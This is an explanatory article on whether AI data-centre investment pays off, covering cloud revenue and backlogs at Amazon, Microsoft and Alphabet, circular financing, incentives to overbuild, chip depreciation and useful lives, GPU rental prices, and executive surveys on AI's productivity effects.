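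Idle machines are a bigger problem than expensive power. Most running costs continue when nobody is renting the chips, and with steady prices the site needs 70% utilisation to break even. Delay can also turn a good project into a bad one if the chips are already bought, because they become outdated before the site has electricity to run them. This helps explain why Microsoft told investors that it had cut the time from a chip's delivery to its first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions over the year.

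A fixed-price contract moves the risk of falling prices to the customer. A three-year contract halves the loss in the example and a five-year contract removes it, provided the customer can pay.

### Rented capacity, better advertising and products not yet sold

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of their capacity, so a large part of their return comes as cloud revenue. But that revenue can include more than rent. Part of Google Cloud's recent growth came from selling its own AI chips, called TPUs, to outside customers, as 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an overview of third-quarter results. Those sales bring in money once, whereas chips that are rented out have to earn back their cost over years.

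Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion on capital expenditure this year, and it earns its return on AI mainly through more effective advertising. Its third-quarter revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion. To calculate the return on its data centres, Meta would need to know how much of that growth would have happened without AI, because of more users, more ads on each page or a stronger advertising market. Each percentage point of growth is worth about $2 billion a year. AI could plausibly have caused 5 of the 26 points, which would add about $10 billion of yearly revenue, or 15, which would add about $31 billion.

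Meta can estimate the revenue gain from a new model more accurately than an outsider can, by showing ads chosen by the model to a random share of users. But if the new model gets better results, advertisers with fixed budgets may shift spending towards users in the test and away from everyone else, in which case part of the measured gain is money Meta would have received anyway. The test also covers only one of the many models that a data centre runs.

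Google Search is an even harder case because AI may both help and hurt it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI investments were driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Yet Search revenue grew only 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first and 17% in the second. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, quotes an investor who describes fears of AI "cannibalizing the franchise". Paid clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, according to the quarterly filing cited in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Neither figure shows how much of the growth came from AI. AI answers may bring people back to ask more questions while giving them less reason to click on an ad.

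Some of the return on AI in search may also be defensive. If Google had built nothing and lost users to chatbots, its revenue might have fallen. Spending that prevents a loss can have a high return even when reported revenue barely moves, but the avoided loss doesn't appear in any accounts.

The return is most uncertain for models and products that do not yet have many paying customers, such as Meta's Muse AI, for which any NPV today is almost entirely a forecast. Meta says Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, Fitzgerald reports. If an answer now costs 10 cents, for example, it would then cost 1 cent, and Muse would be profitable only if users or advertisers paid more than that per answer. Meta says profit has to wait until revenue reaches scale.

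When a company uses capacity for its own research, the cost also includes the rent it could have charged for it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company had to fund its own research and models and was turning some business away, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If the builder in the example uses a quarter of its rentable hours to train its own model, it gives up $100 million of revenue in the first year, which the model has to earn back.

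### What cloud growth and margins say about the return

The best public evidence comes from the three large cloud businesses, which all grew fast in the third quarter of 2026. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, had revenue of about $33.2 billion, according to 王. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an account of Amazon's earnings call, reports the company's order backlog.

| Third quarter of 2026 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
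|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $46.0bn | $33.2bn | $30.7bn |
| Growth from a year earlier | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Operating margin | 38.7% | Not published | 36.2% |
| Contract backlog | $578bn | $677bn (all Microsoft's commercial business) | $567.7bn (all of Alphabet) |

AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion and Google Cloud's from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. Both published margins also rose, from about 35% at AWS and about 24% at Google Cloud. The nearest available figure for Microsoft is the gross margin of Microsoft Cloud, a wider group of products that includes office software. It was 65% in the June quarter, down from a year earlier partly because of spending on AI infrastructure. A gross margin leaves out research and sales costs, so it can't be compared with the other two.

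These results show that there is demand for the capacity, but they are weaker evidence that it will repay its cost. The invented data centre shows why. Spreading its $1 billion cost over six years adds about $167 million a year in depreciation, which leaves a first-year operating profit of $113 million on revenue of $400 million, a margin of 28%. That first-year margin is the same whether revenue then holds steady or falls 15% a year. If revenue falls, the margin drops to 16% in the second year and about 1% in the third.

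Fast growth can hide this for some time. Suppose a company orders $1 billion of such capacity in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $4 billion in the third, and every order follows the falling path. In the third year, its overall margin is 22% because most of its equipment is new, even though every order will lose money. Actual margins are well above 22% and rising, which is encouraging, but they also include profits from ordinary storage, databases and software.

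Comparing the growth in profit with the money invested is more useful, though still crude. Google Cloud's quarterly operating profit rose by $7.5 billion in a year, or $30 billion annualised. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the extra pre-tax profit is at most 23% of the year's investment. The true return on cloud equipment could be higher, because some of the capex was for Search and some of the machines were not yet running, or lower, because the profit includes sales of TPUs and better results from older equipment. Whether 23% a year is a good return also depends on how long the profit lasts.

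### How much of the backlog depends on a few AI developers

Contract backlog, which companies report as remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have signed for but the company hasn't yet earned. The three companies' backlogs total about $1.8 trillion. A long contract protects the builder from falling prices, but only while the contract lasts and the customer can pay.

Microsoft, which gives the most detail, said its backlog at the end of June had an average duration of 2.3 years and that it expected to earn about 30% of it within twelve months. The average covers office software as well as computing, so contracts with AI developers may run longer. Still, 2.3 years is much shorter than the six years the hypothetical data centre has to earn back its cost.

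Much of Microsoft's backlog also comes from a single customer, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The backlog was $678 billion at the end of June, up 84% from about $368 billion a year earlier. Without OpenAI, it was up only 25%. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least $217 billion of the backlog, or 32%. This minimum assumes that none of the backlog a year earlier was OpenAI's, in which case the other customers' contracts grew from $368 billion to $461 billion. If OpenAI already had a share then, its present share is larger.

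In October 2025, an analyst asked about concentration in Microsoft's $392 billion backlog. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said it covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", CRN Asia reported. That total did not yet include OpenAI's new commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). A year later the backlog was $285 billion higher, which is consistent with OpenAI's commitment accounting for much of the increase.

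*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11% of the company's total revenue. Even if all of that was Azure revenue, it was at most 30% of Azure's total. But *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an outside analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. The share of AI revenue is the most relevant of the three for judging the return on AI data centres, but it is also the least certain because it is an outsider's estimate.

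Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the companies that develop the leading AI models, and that these customers accounted for all the growth in its backlog between March and June. Without OpenAI, the backlog is growing about as fast as Microsoft Cloud's revenue, which rose 27%. That growth is healthy but far below the headline 84%, which includes OpenAI.

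The evidence for Alphabet is less direct. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google Cloud's backlog was $155 billion in October 2025, and mentioned a recent deal with Anthropic and a six-year, $10 billion contract with Meta. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, the backlog nearly doubled to over $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Google Cloud added more than $200 billion of contracts in a quarter when its revenue was about $20 billion. Ordinary companies rarely sign contracts on that scale, so a few very large customers probably account for most of the increase.

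Amazon says AWS signed new agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and others between its July and October earnings reports. Meta and Oracle also build their own data centres. When one builder rents from another, the contract counts as demand for the second, but the money must come from elsewhere, such as Meta's advertisers or Oracle's customers. Adding up the builders' backlogs can therefore count the same final demand more than once.

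### Customers that the cloud companies finance

The cloud companies also own shares in some of the AI developers that rent from them. Microsoft has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Alphabet have stakes in Anthropic. Critics call the arrangement circular financing, because some of the money a cloud company invests can return to it as revenue.

Suppose the owner of the invented data centre buys $400 million of new shares in an AI developer, which spends all of the money renting the site for a year. The owner reports $400 million of revenue and an operating profit of $113 million. But its cash falls by $120 million, the cost of running the site, because the rent only returns the $400 million it paid for the shares. It now holds those shares, so the first year's return depends on what they turn out to be worth.

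The arrangement is legitimate if the developer has a growing business of its own. A supplier may sensibly accept shares from a promising customer that is short of cash, and the revenue is less circular the more the developer pays out of its own sales. But if the developer fails, the cloud company loses the value of its shares and the rest of the contract at the same time, and has to find new tenants for its machines when demand is probably weak.

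Rent from the developer counts toward the cloud business's operating profit, while changes in the value of the shares are recorded outside it. These changes can be large. Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft one of $3.2 billion in the June quarter of 2026. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026 after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026) names Anthropic and SpaceX among those holdings. None of these gains and losses affected the cloud margins in the table.

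Alphabet's filing contains two more such links. Its backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, Rijo reports. That is only 3% of the total. Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it may have to pay if the tenants do not. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, Alphabet could lose money on other companies' data centres as well as its own.

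### Why executives would rather build too much

Executives who approve these investments argue that building too little would cost them more than building too much. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors that spreading the capex over 25 years might be more convenient but wasn't possible (Fitzgerald). He said Amazon is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio). Hood said of Microsoft in October, "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

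A company without enough data centre capacity can lose more than the rent it would have earned on the missing machines. Amazon says AI customers also buy more ordinary cloud services, so a customer who goes to a rival for AI may take that other business along, and moving it back later is expensive.

Suppose the data centre in the example has only two possible futures. If demand is strong, revenue holds steady and the data centre gains $219 million. If demand is weak, revenue falls 15% a year and it loses $263 million. A company that loses nothing by waiting should build only if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 55%. But if waiting would cost it $300 million of other business when demand is strong, it should build at any chance above 34%. Between 34% and 55%, the company therefore has good reason to build even though it expects the data centre itself to lose money on average.

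Economists would describe spare capacity as an option, because it lets the company serve extra demand if it arrives. The company has to commit to that capacity early because data centres take so long to build. The option is worth more if the machines can do several jobs. Nadella has stressed the value of "fungible" capacity, which Microsoft can switch from one use to another.

Faster growth also reduces the cost of overbuilding. If demand grows 40% a year, the rate Jassy forecasts for AWS in both 2027 and 2028, a company with 20% more capacity than it needs will fill it in about six and a half months. If demand grows only 10% a year, filling the same excess takes almost two years, about a third of the chips' assumed life. The case for risking excess capacity therefore depends on the same growth forecast that justifies building in the first place. If that forecast is too high, the company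 will have too many machines and take longer to fill them.

Waiting has option value because a company can learn more about demand before it pays. It can also secure land, power and a building now and order the chips later, which would postpone about two-thirds of the cost in the example. Long-term supply contracts help a company get scarce equipment, but they reduce this freedom because the company must pay for much of the equipment even if demand is lower than expected. Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, which cover chips, servers and electricity but also things like video rights.

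### How sensible decisions can lower everyone's return

The rent a data centre earns depends on how much the company's rivals build as well as on demand, and those rivals have heard the executives' argument too. That argument treats the strength of demand as outside the company's control.

Suppose two cloud companies each consider building the $1 billion data centre, and demand is enough to keep one such centre full at steady prices. If both build, competition pushes revenue down by 15% a year. If only one builds, the other loses $300 million of existing business. The table gives one company's result.

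| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company builds** | −$263m | +$219m |
| **Company waits** | −$300m | $0 |

Building is the better choice whatever the rival does. It limits the loss to $263 million if the rival builds and earns $219 million if the rival waits. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and lose $263 million each, although both would have been better off if neither had built. They can't easily agree to build less, because competition law generally forbids rivals from limiting supply together.

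The result depends on how much business a company loses by waiting. If the loss were $200 million instead of $300 million, a company that expected its rival to build would do better to stay out, and only one data centre would be built. This is why Amazon's claim about the link between AI and ordinary cloud services matters. A closer link gives each company more reason to build and increases the risk that all of them build too much.

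The example also assumes that demand is fixed, which is too pessimistic. Cheaper computing attracts new uses. If prices fall by 15% and customers buy 30% more hours, the industry's revenue rises by about 10%. But a growing market doesn't guarantee a good return on existing machines, because a data centre that is already full has no more hours to sell. Its revenue still falls by 15%, and the additional revenue goes to whoever builds the next data centre.

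So far, the large cloud companies have all been building, and their results do not look like the worst outcome in the table. They say demand exceeds supply, and margins at AWS and Google Cloud have risen. But this evidence covers only the capacity running in September 2026, and much of this year's record capex will start earning later. 王 reports that the industry expects capex of $1.3 trillion next year, and that the credit-rating agency S&P Global lists overcapacity among the risks it is watching. Utilisation and revenue per chip would probably give the earliest warning of a glut, but cloud companies do not normally publish either.

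## How the assumed life of AI chips changes reported profit

The margins that cloud companies report depend partly on how long they expect their servers to last. A company that pays $60 billion for servers records depreciation of $10 billion a year if it expects to use them for six years, and $20 billion a year if it expects three. It pays the supplier the same amount either way. If the servers run for six years, profit under the three-year assumption is $10 billion a year lower for the first three years and $10 billion a year higher for the next three than under the six-year assumption.

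A company can also change its estimate. Suppose it first assumes its servers will last six years, then decides after two that they will last only four in total. It has recorded $20 billion of the cost by then, so it has to spread the remaining $40 billion over two years, and the yearly charge doubles to $20 billion.

| Depreciation, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
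|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Three years throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six years, cut to four after year 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four years throughout | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

With hindsight, the company's profit was $5 billion too high in each of the first two years and $5 billion too low in each of the next two. But the company doesn't correct the earlier accounts. Accounting rules treat a useful life as an estimate, and a company that revises an estimate because it has learned something new applies the change only from then on. It restates old accounts to fix errors, such as overlooking facts it had at the time. Otherwise, companies would have to restate their accounts whenever a forecast turned out wrong. Investors therefore see profit drop by $10 billion in the third year, even if the servers earn the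 same as before.

Depreciation also starts later than the spending. According to Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), the company records costs as "construction in progress" and begins to depreciate an asset only once it is in place and ready for use. The delay is meant to put the expense in the years when the asset is used, so a server in an unfinished data center is not yet depreciated.

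At the end of 2025, Amazon had $71.7 billion of construction in progress, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier, and Meta had $50.5 billion, up from $26.8 billion. If all of Meta's construction in progress became servers, the company's yearly depreciation would rise by about $9 billion, though some of it will become buildings, which last longer. Depreciation starts only when a chip enters service, so if a chip waits a year for electricity and the company then gives it a six-year life, the company is assuming that the chip will still be useful seven years after delivery.

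### The lives that companies use

Amazon (2026) and Microsoft (2026) state the current useful lives of their servers in their annual reports. Hudson Labs, a financial research company, quotes Meta's current and earlier useful lives from Meta's filings. Alphabet's figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2025), which dates it to 2023.

| Company | Life of servers and network equipment | Changes |
|---|---|---|
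| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Servers from 5 to 6 years in January 2024; some equipment back to 5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | In use by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | From 4–5 years in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
| Oracle | Within a range of 1 to 40 years that also covers buildings | Lengthened in recent years |

In a filing that Hudson Labs quotes, Microsoft justified assuming a longer life for its equipment by citing advances in technology and better software for running the equipment. Meta's switch to a longer assumed life reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

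Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said it did so because technology, particularly AI, was developing faster. Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting, found in Amazon's filings that the shorter assumed life cut net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Amazon had also recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

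Microsoft has since extended the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, effective July 2026. CFO Dive (2026) reports that the company based the change on "our operating history and expected use of these assets". Depreciation on $15 billion of new buildings would then be $600 million a year instead of $1 billion.

### Burry's estimate and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks companies depreciate their servers over far too many years. In late 2025 he estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". His estimate averages about $59 billion a year across several companies, which is more than a third of Microsoft's operating profit in its latest financial year.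 Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument by another critic, Brightman, who contrasts chips with the steel mills and rail tracks of earlier investment booms, which their owners depreciated over 40 to 45 years.

The size of any understatement of depreciation depends on how fast purchases grow as well as on the assumed life. A company that buys $60 billion of servers every year eventually records $60 billion of depreciation a year whatever life it assumes, so assuming too long a life inflates profit mainly while purchases are growing. Purchases have grown a great deal since Burry made his estimate, so the same assumptions would probably produce a larger figure today.

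Nvidia, which sells most of these chips and has an interest in the answer, replied that its customers assume a life of four to six years based on how long they have seen chips stay in use, according to the National Law Review. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes how chips that no longer suit the most demanding jobs can stay in use by answering routine requests from users.

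In defence of the companies, the accounting analyst Steve Cooper points out in *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) that a useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset, so Amazon and Meta can both be right when they assign different lives to similar machines. Resale value also affects the annual expense. A company that expects to sell its $60 billion of servers for $24 billion after three years has to depreciate only $36 billion, or $12 billion a year. That is close to the $10 billion a year that a company would record if it kept the same servers for six years and then scrapped them.

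Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to assume realistic lives, because an overlong one leads to higher charges or a loss on early retirement, which they have to explain to investors. Amazon's $920 million charge is an example. This incentive seems weak during a boom, when the extra profit on new servers can outweigh the corrections on older ones. Cooper concedes that companies may leave such losses out of the adjusted profit figures they prefer investors to look at.

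Cooper's own complaints are about the accounting rules. Because companies apply a revised life only to later years, depreciation can be a poor guide to performance and future capital spending. US rules also don't require companies to depreciate the main parts of an asset separately, although international rules do.

Depreciating chips separately from longer-lived equipment can change reported profit even when the average life is correct. Suppose $40 billion of the $60 billion order is chips that last four years and $20 billion is racks and cabling that last ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years, so a single schedule charges $10 billion a year. Separate schedules charge $12 billion a year for the first four years and $2 billion a year for the next six. The single schedule makes reported profit $2 billion a year higher in the first four years.

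### Whether old chips still work

Much of the dispute arises because people use "life" to mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its accounting life is the period over which the company spreads the chip's cost. Its economic life ends when the owner would do better to switch it off or replace it.

Physical failure looks like the least serious worry. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, collected evidence on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs:

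- Meta had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of them, which is where a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from. But Meta was counting interruptions, and a restart fixes most memory errors.
- The American supercomputing centre NCSA replaced only six chips in its Delta system, out of 448 A100s observed for 895 days and 608 H100s observed for 146 days. That works out at 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100.
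- Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of the older V100 chips at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a serious type of memory error.

The H100 rate is based on about two replacements in under five months, so it could be several times too low, and it is weak evidence of how the chips will age. But even if 3% failed each year, more than 80% of the chips would still be working after six years.

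Retirement dates also suggest that AI chips can work for more than three years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Azure retired the V100 after eight. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason in either case. These ages are counted from each model's launch, but cloud companies keep buying a model for years afterward. Any V100s that Azure bought in 2020 had served only five years when it retired them in 2025. The evidence makes a physical limit of three years very unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the average chip serves for eight years.

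### Whether old chips earn enough

A working chip can still be a poor investment. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, tried to find out how much an outsider can learn about this at Meta. He reconstructed a picture of the company's fleet of AI chips from public data and put all his assumptions in a public spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has revealed more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to read.

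Rajgopal concludes that a company's accounting can be wrong, and its investment can earn too little, even if its old chips still work. He asks separately whether the company spreads the chips' cost over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep its competitive position, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still lose money on it. It may also need to buy new chips quickly to keep up with rivals, even if the old ones would be useful for years.

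People who argue about what an old chip is worth also measure its value in different ways. A hypothetical chip bought three years ago for $40,000 has $20,000 left in the accounts if it is assumed to last six years. A buyer might pay $15,000 for it, a new chip might do the same work for $8,000, and its owner might still expect to earn $25,000 from it. All four numbers can be correct. Rajgopal notes that outsiders can't see the owner's estimate, and that it rests on managers' forecasts, which tend to be optimistic.

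Meta publishes only broad totals, so Rajgopal had to estimate what was in the fleet. Meta reports that its servers and network assets at the end of 2025 had cost $98.0 billion. Spreading that cost over 5.5 years gives a yearly charge of about $18 billion, while spreading it over four years gives nearly $25 billion. Both figures are rough, because the total probably includes old equipment that is already fully depreciated. A table of how many chips Meta put into service and retired each year would allow a much better test. A US rule that takes effect for Microsoft in its 2028 financial year will require companies to show the depreciation within each line of expense, but this will not reveal the age of the chips.

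Rental prices give some evidence of what chips earn when companies rent them out. Zeoli reports that an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. The price on one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 as capacity became scarce again. The older A100 cost $4.10 an hour at AWS in 2020 and now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Owners still make money by keeping an A100 on, because running it costs only about $0.40 an hour, including data-centre space. In August, the cloud company CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029.

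So the A100 has an economic life of at least six years, but its early years were worth far more than its later ones. Zeoli found the same pattern for an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server and network. Zeoli calculated that it would earn about $101,000 in cash over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

Those first two years included an extraordinary shortage, so this example uses more cautious assumptions. The chip again costs $40,000 and works 70% of the time. Its rent starts at $2.75 an hour, the H100's short-term price in September 2026, and then falls by 18% a year, as the A100's did.

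| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash after running costs | $14,400 | $11,400 | $8,900 | $6,800 | $5,200 | $3,800 | $50,500 |
| Depreciation over six years | $6,700 | $6,700 | $6,700 | $6,700 | $6,700 | $6,700 | $40,000 |
| Profit | $7,700 | $4,700 | $2,200 | $200 | −$1,500 | −$2,900 | $10,500 |

Half the cash arrives in the first two years. Six years is a defensible accounting life because the chip brings in cash every year, but the firm reports a loss on it in the last two. The early profits also make the investment look better than it is, since the cash has a present value of slightly less than $40,000 at a 10% discount rate.

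Accounting rules only partly protect against this. US companies must write equipment down if the undiscounted cash they still expect from it is less than its value in the accounts. By the end of the second year this chip fails that test, with $24,700 of cash to come and $26,700 left in the accounts. But companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, as Rajgopal explains, so newer chips or a profitable software business can bring in enough cash for the whole group to pass.

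Another depreciation method, sum-of-years-digits, would follow the cash more closely. Over six years, the digits add up to 21, so the method charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. For the $40,000 chip, the annual charge falls from $11,400 to $1,900. Zeoli says nobody in the industry uses this method. Lenders are more cautious, since loans secured on GPUs typically run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does.

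Zeoli also modelled a whole fleet whose chips earn most of their cash early. Equal yearly depreciation charges take up 29% of the fleet's cash after running costs when it grows by 75% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. About ten percentage points of margin would therefore disappear if growth stopped, even if no chip failed early and no company changed its accounting. The exact number depends on the unusual prices of 2023, but growth would raise the margin at other prices too, provided that rents keep falling as chips age.

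These rental figures may overstate the value of old chips to a company that is short of electricity. If it can't get power for new chips elsewhere, keeping an old chip means giving up the larger profit that a new one would earn in its place. The company may then have good reason to replace a chip that still works and easily covers its own running costs.

### Which measures of return depend on the assumed life

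Suppose the $60 billion of servers bring in $40 billion of revenue a year and cost $15 billion a year to run. The table leaves out tax and bases return on invested capital (ROIC) on the servers' book value at the start of the year.

| $ billion | Year 1, six-year life | Year 1, three-year life | Year 4, six-year life | Year 4, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
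| Operating profit | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Operating margin | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| ROIC | 25% | 8% | 50% | No capital left |
| Operating cash flow | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Free cash flow | −35 | −35 | 25 | 25 |

The assumed life changes operating profit and margin. It also changes ROIC, because it affects both the profit and the capital used to calculate it. It does not change either cash flow line. Including tax would not alter this for an American company, because it calculates its tax bill under separate depreciation rules.

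Leases are an exception. US companies normally classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and 75% is a common threshold. A 15-year lease covers all of a building's 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so assuming the longer life can make it an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft's longer building life will therefore move some future leases out of its reported capex, as its finance chief, Amy Hood, explained in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026). Microsoft pays the landlord the same amount, but its free cash flow may look worse, because rent on an operating lease reduces operating cash flow, while most of the payment on a finance lease counts as repaying debt.

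Net present value and payback period are calculated from cash flows, so the chip life assumed in the accounts affects them only if a manager also uses it to forecast how long the chips will earn money.

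## What executives say AI has returned so far

Most companies that use AI do not publish what it earns them, so much of the evidence on their returns comes from asking executives. Economists ran two large surveys around the end of 2025. In both, most firms used or paid for AI, but few had seen much effect on sales or staff numbers. Executives expected larger effects soon.

### Effects on productivity and jobs in four countries

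For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026 by adding the same questions to four existing business surveys, three of them run by central banks. They asked how AI had affected headcount and productivity, measured as "the volume of sales per employee", over the past three years, and what effect executives expected over the next three. Respondents could choose no effect, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or a rise or fall of more than 5%.

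| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on employment so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average productivity gain expected over three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Yotzov and colleagues put the share with no effect at "over 80%" in their February abstract and at nine in ten in the March revision.

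Light use probably explains part of the gap between the 69% of firms that use AI and the 11% that report any effect on productivity. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. The question was also about sales per employee, which saved time does not change until the firm sells more or employs fewer people. An executive would also struggle to notice a gain of half a percent, and would probably answer "no impact".

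Firms reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the past three years. Only about one in nine reported any effect, so the average gain among those firms was about 2.6%.

Even over the next three years, 60% of firms expect AI to have no effect on their productivity. Another 25% expect a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expect more than 5%. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted the smaller gains as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%. The 12% of firms expecting larger gains therefore contribute 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average. If those firms actually expect 15%, the average should be about 2.3%.

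The average also depends on how many firms answered in each country. About 2,700 German firms and 1,100 American firms did, according to a Bank of England presentation, so the cautious German answers count for more than the American ones. Weighting the countries by the size of their workforces would bring the average closer to the American figure.

Executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% and raise output by 0.8% over the same three years, so about half of the expected productivity gain would come from selling more and half from employing fewer people. British firms that expect employment to fall think about two-thirds of the reduction will come from hiring less. But when about 3,000 American employees answered the same questions in December 2025, on average they expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%.

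Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by citing the executives' record. In one of the panels, firms that had expected ten percentage points more sales growth than others grew about five points more. This shows that executives can partly predict their own firms' sales growth over the next year, but it is weaker evidence for a three-year forecast about a technology that most of them say has not yet affected their business.

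### What American finance executives spent

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives, most of them CFOs, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. According to their *Internet Appendix*, 602 came from the panel of The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and answered between November 11 and December 8, 2025. The other 132 came from two business networks and Duke's alumni, and answered by mid-January. The panel's response rate was 24%, or 45% counting only executives who had taken part in the previous two years.

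The median firm had 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. It planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

| | Small firms | Large firms (500 or more employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Median AI budget for 2026 | $12,500 | $300,000 |
| Median budget per employee | $357 | $258 |
| Share going to subscriptions, services and training | 65% | 54% |

A few firms spend very large amounts, which raised the average budget to $8.3 million. Nearly 60% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% planned to in 2026, so many were only starting. Among those that had not invested in 2025, 42% said the technology was too immature, which was the most common reason.

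### Why perceived gains exceed implied ones

Baslandze and colleagues measured the productivity gain in two ways. They asked each executive directly how AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated the change from two other answers:

Implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 2% and reduced its staff by 1%, the implied gain would be 3%. The two methods gave very different averages.

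| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that executives reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

For 2026, the implied gain is 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones. The paper calls these figures medians, but they look like averages because together they produce the overall average of 1.8%. The appendix gives the median for all firms as zero, so at least half expected no implied gain in 2026, while at least a quarter expected 3% or more. The largest gains were in finance and other highly skilled services.

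Baslandze and colleagues think the two measures differ mainly because staff may work faster, or produce something better, well before customers pay more for it. Their summary, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), adds that executives seem to count smoother workflows and greater organisational capacity as productivity. The economist Robert Solow noticed something similar in 1987, when computers were widely used but their effect did not show up in the productivity statistics.

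The gains executives reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, which may mean that revenue arrives later. But both numbers come from the same questionnaire, and the 2026 number is a forecast, so the match shows that executives expect the revenue to follow, not that it will.

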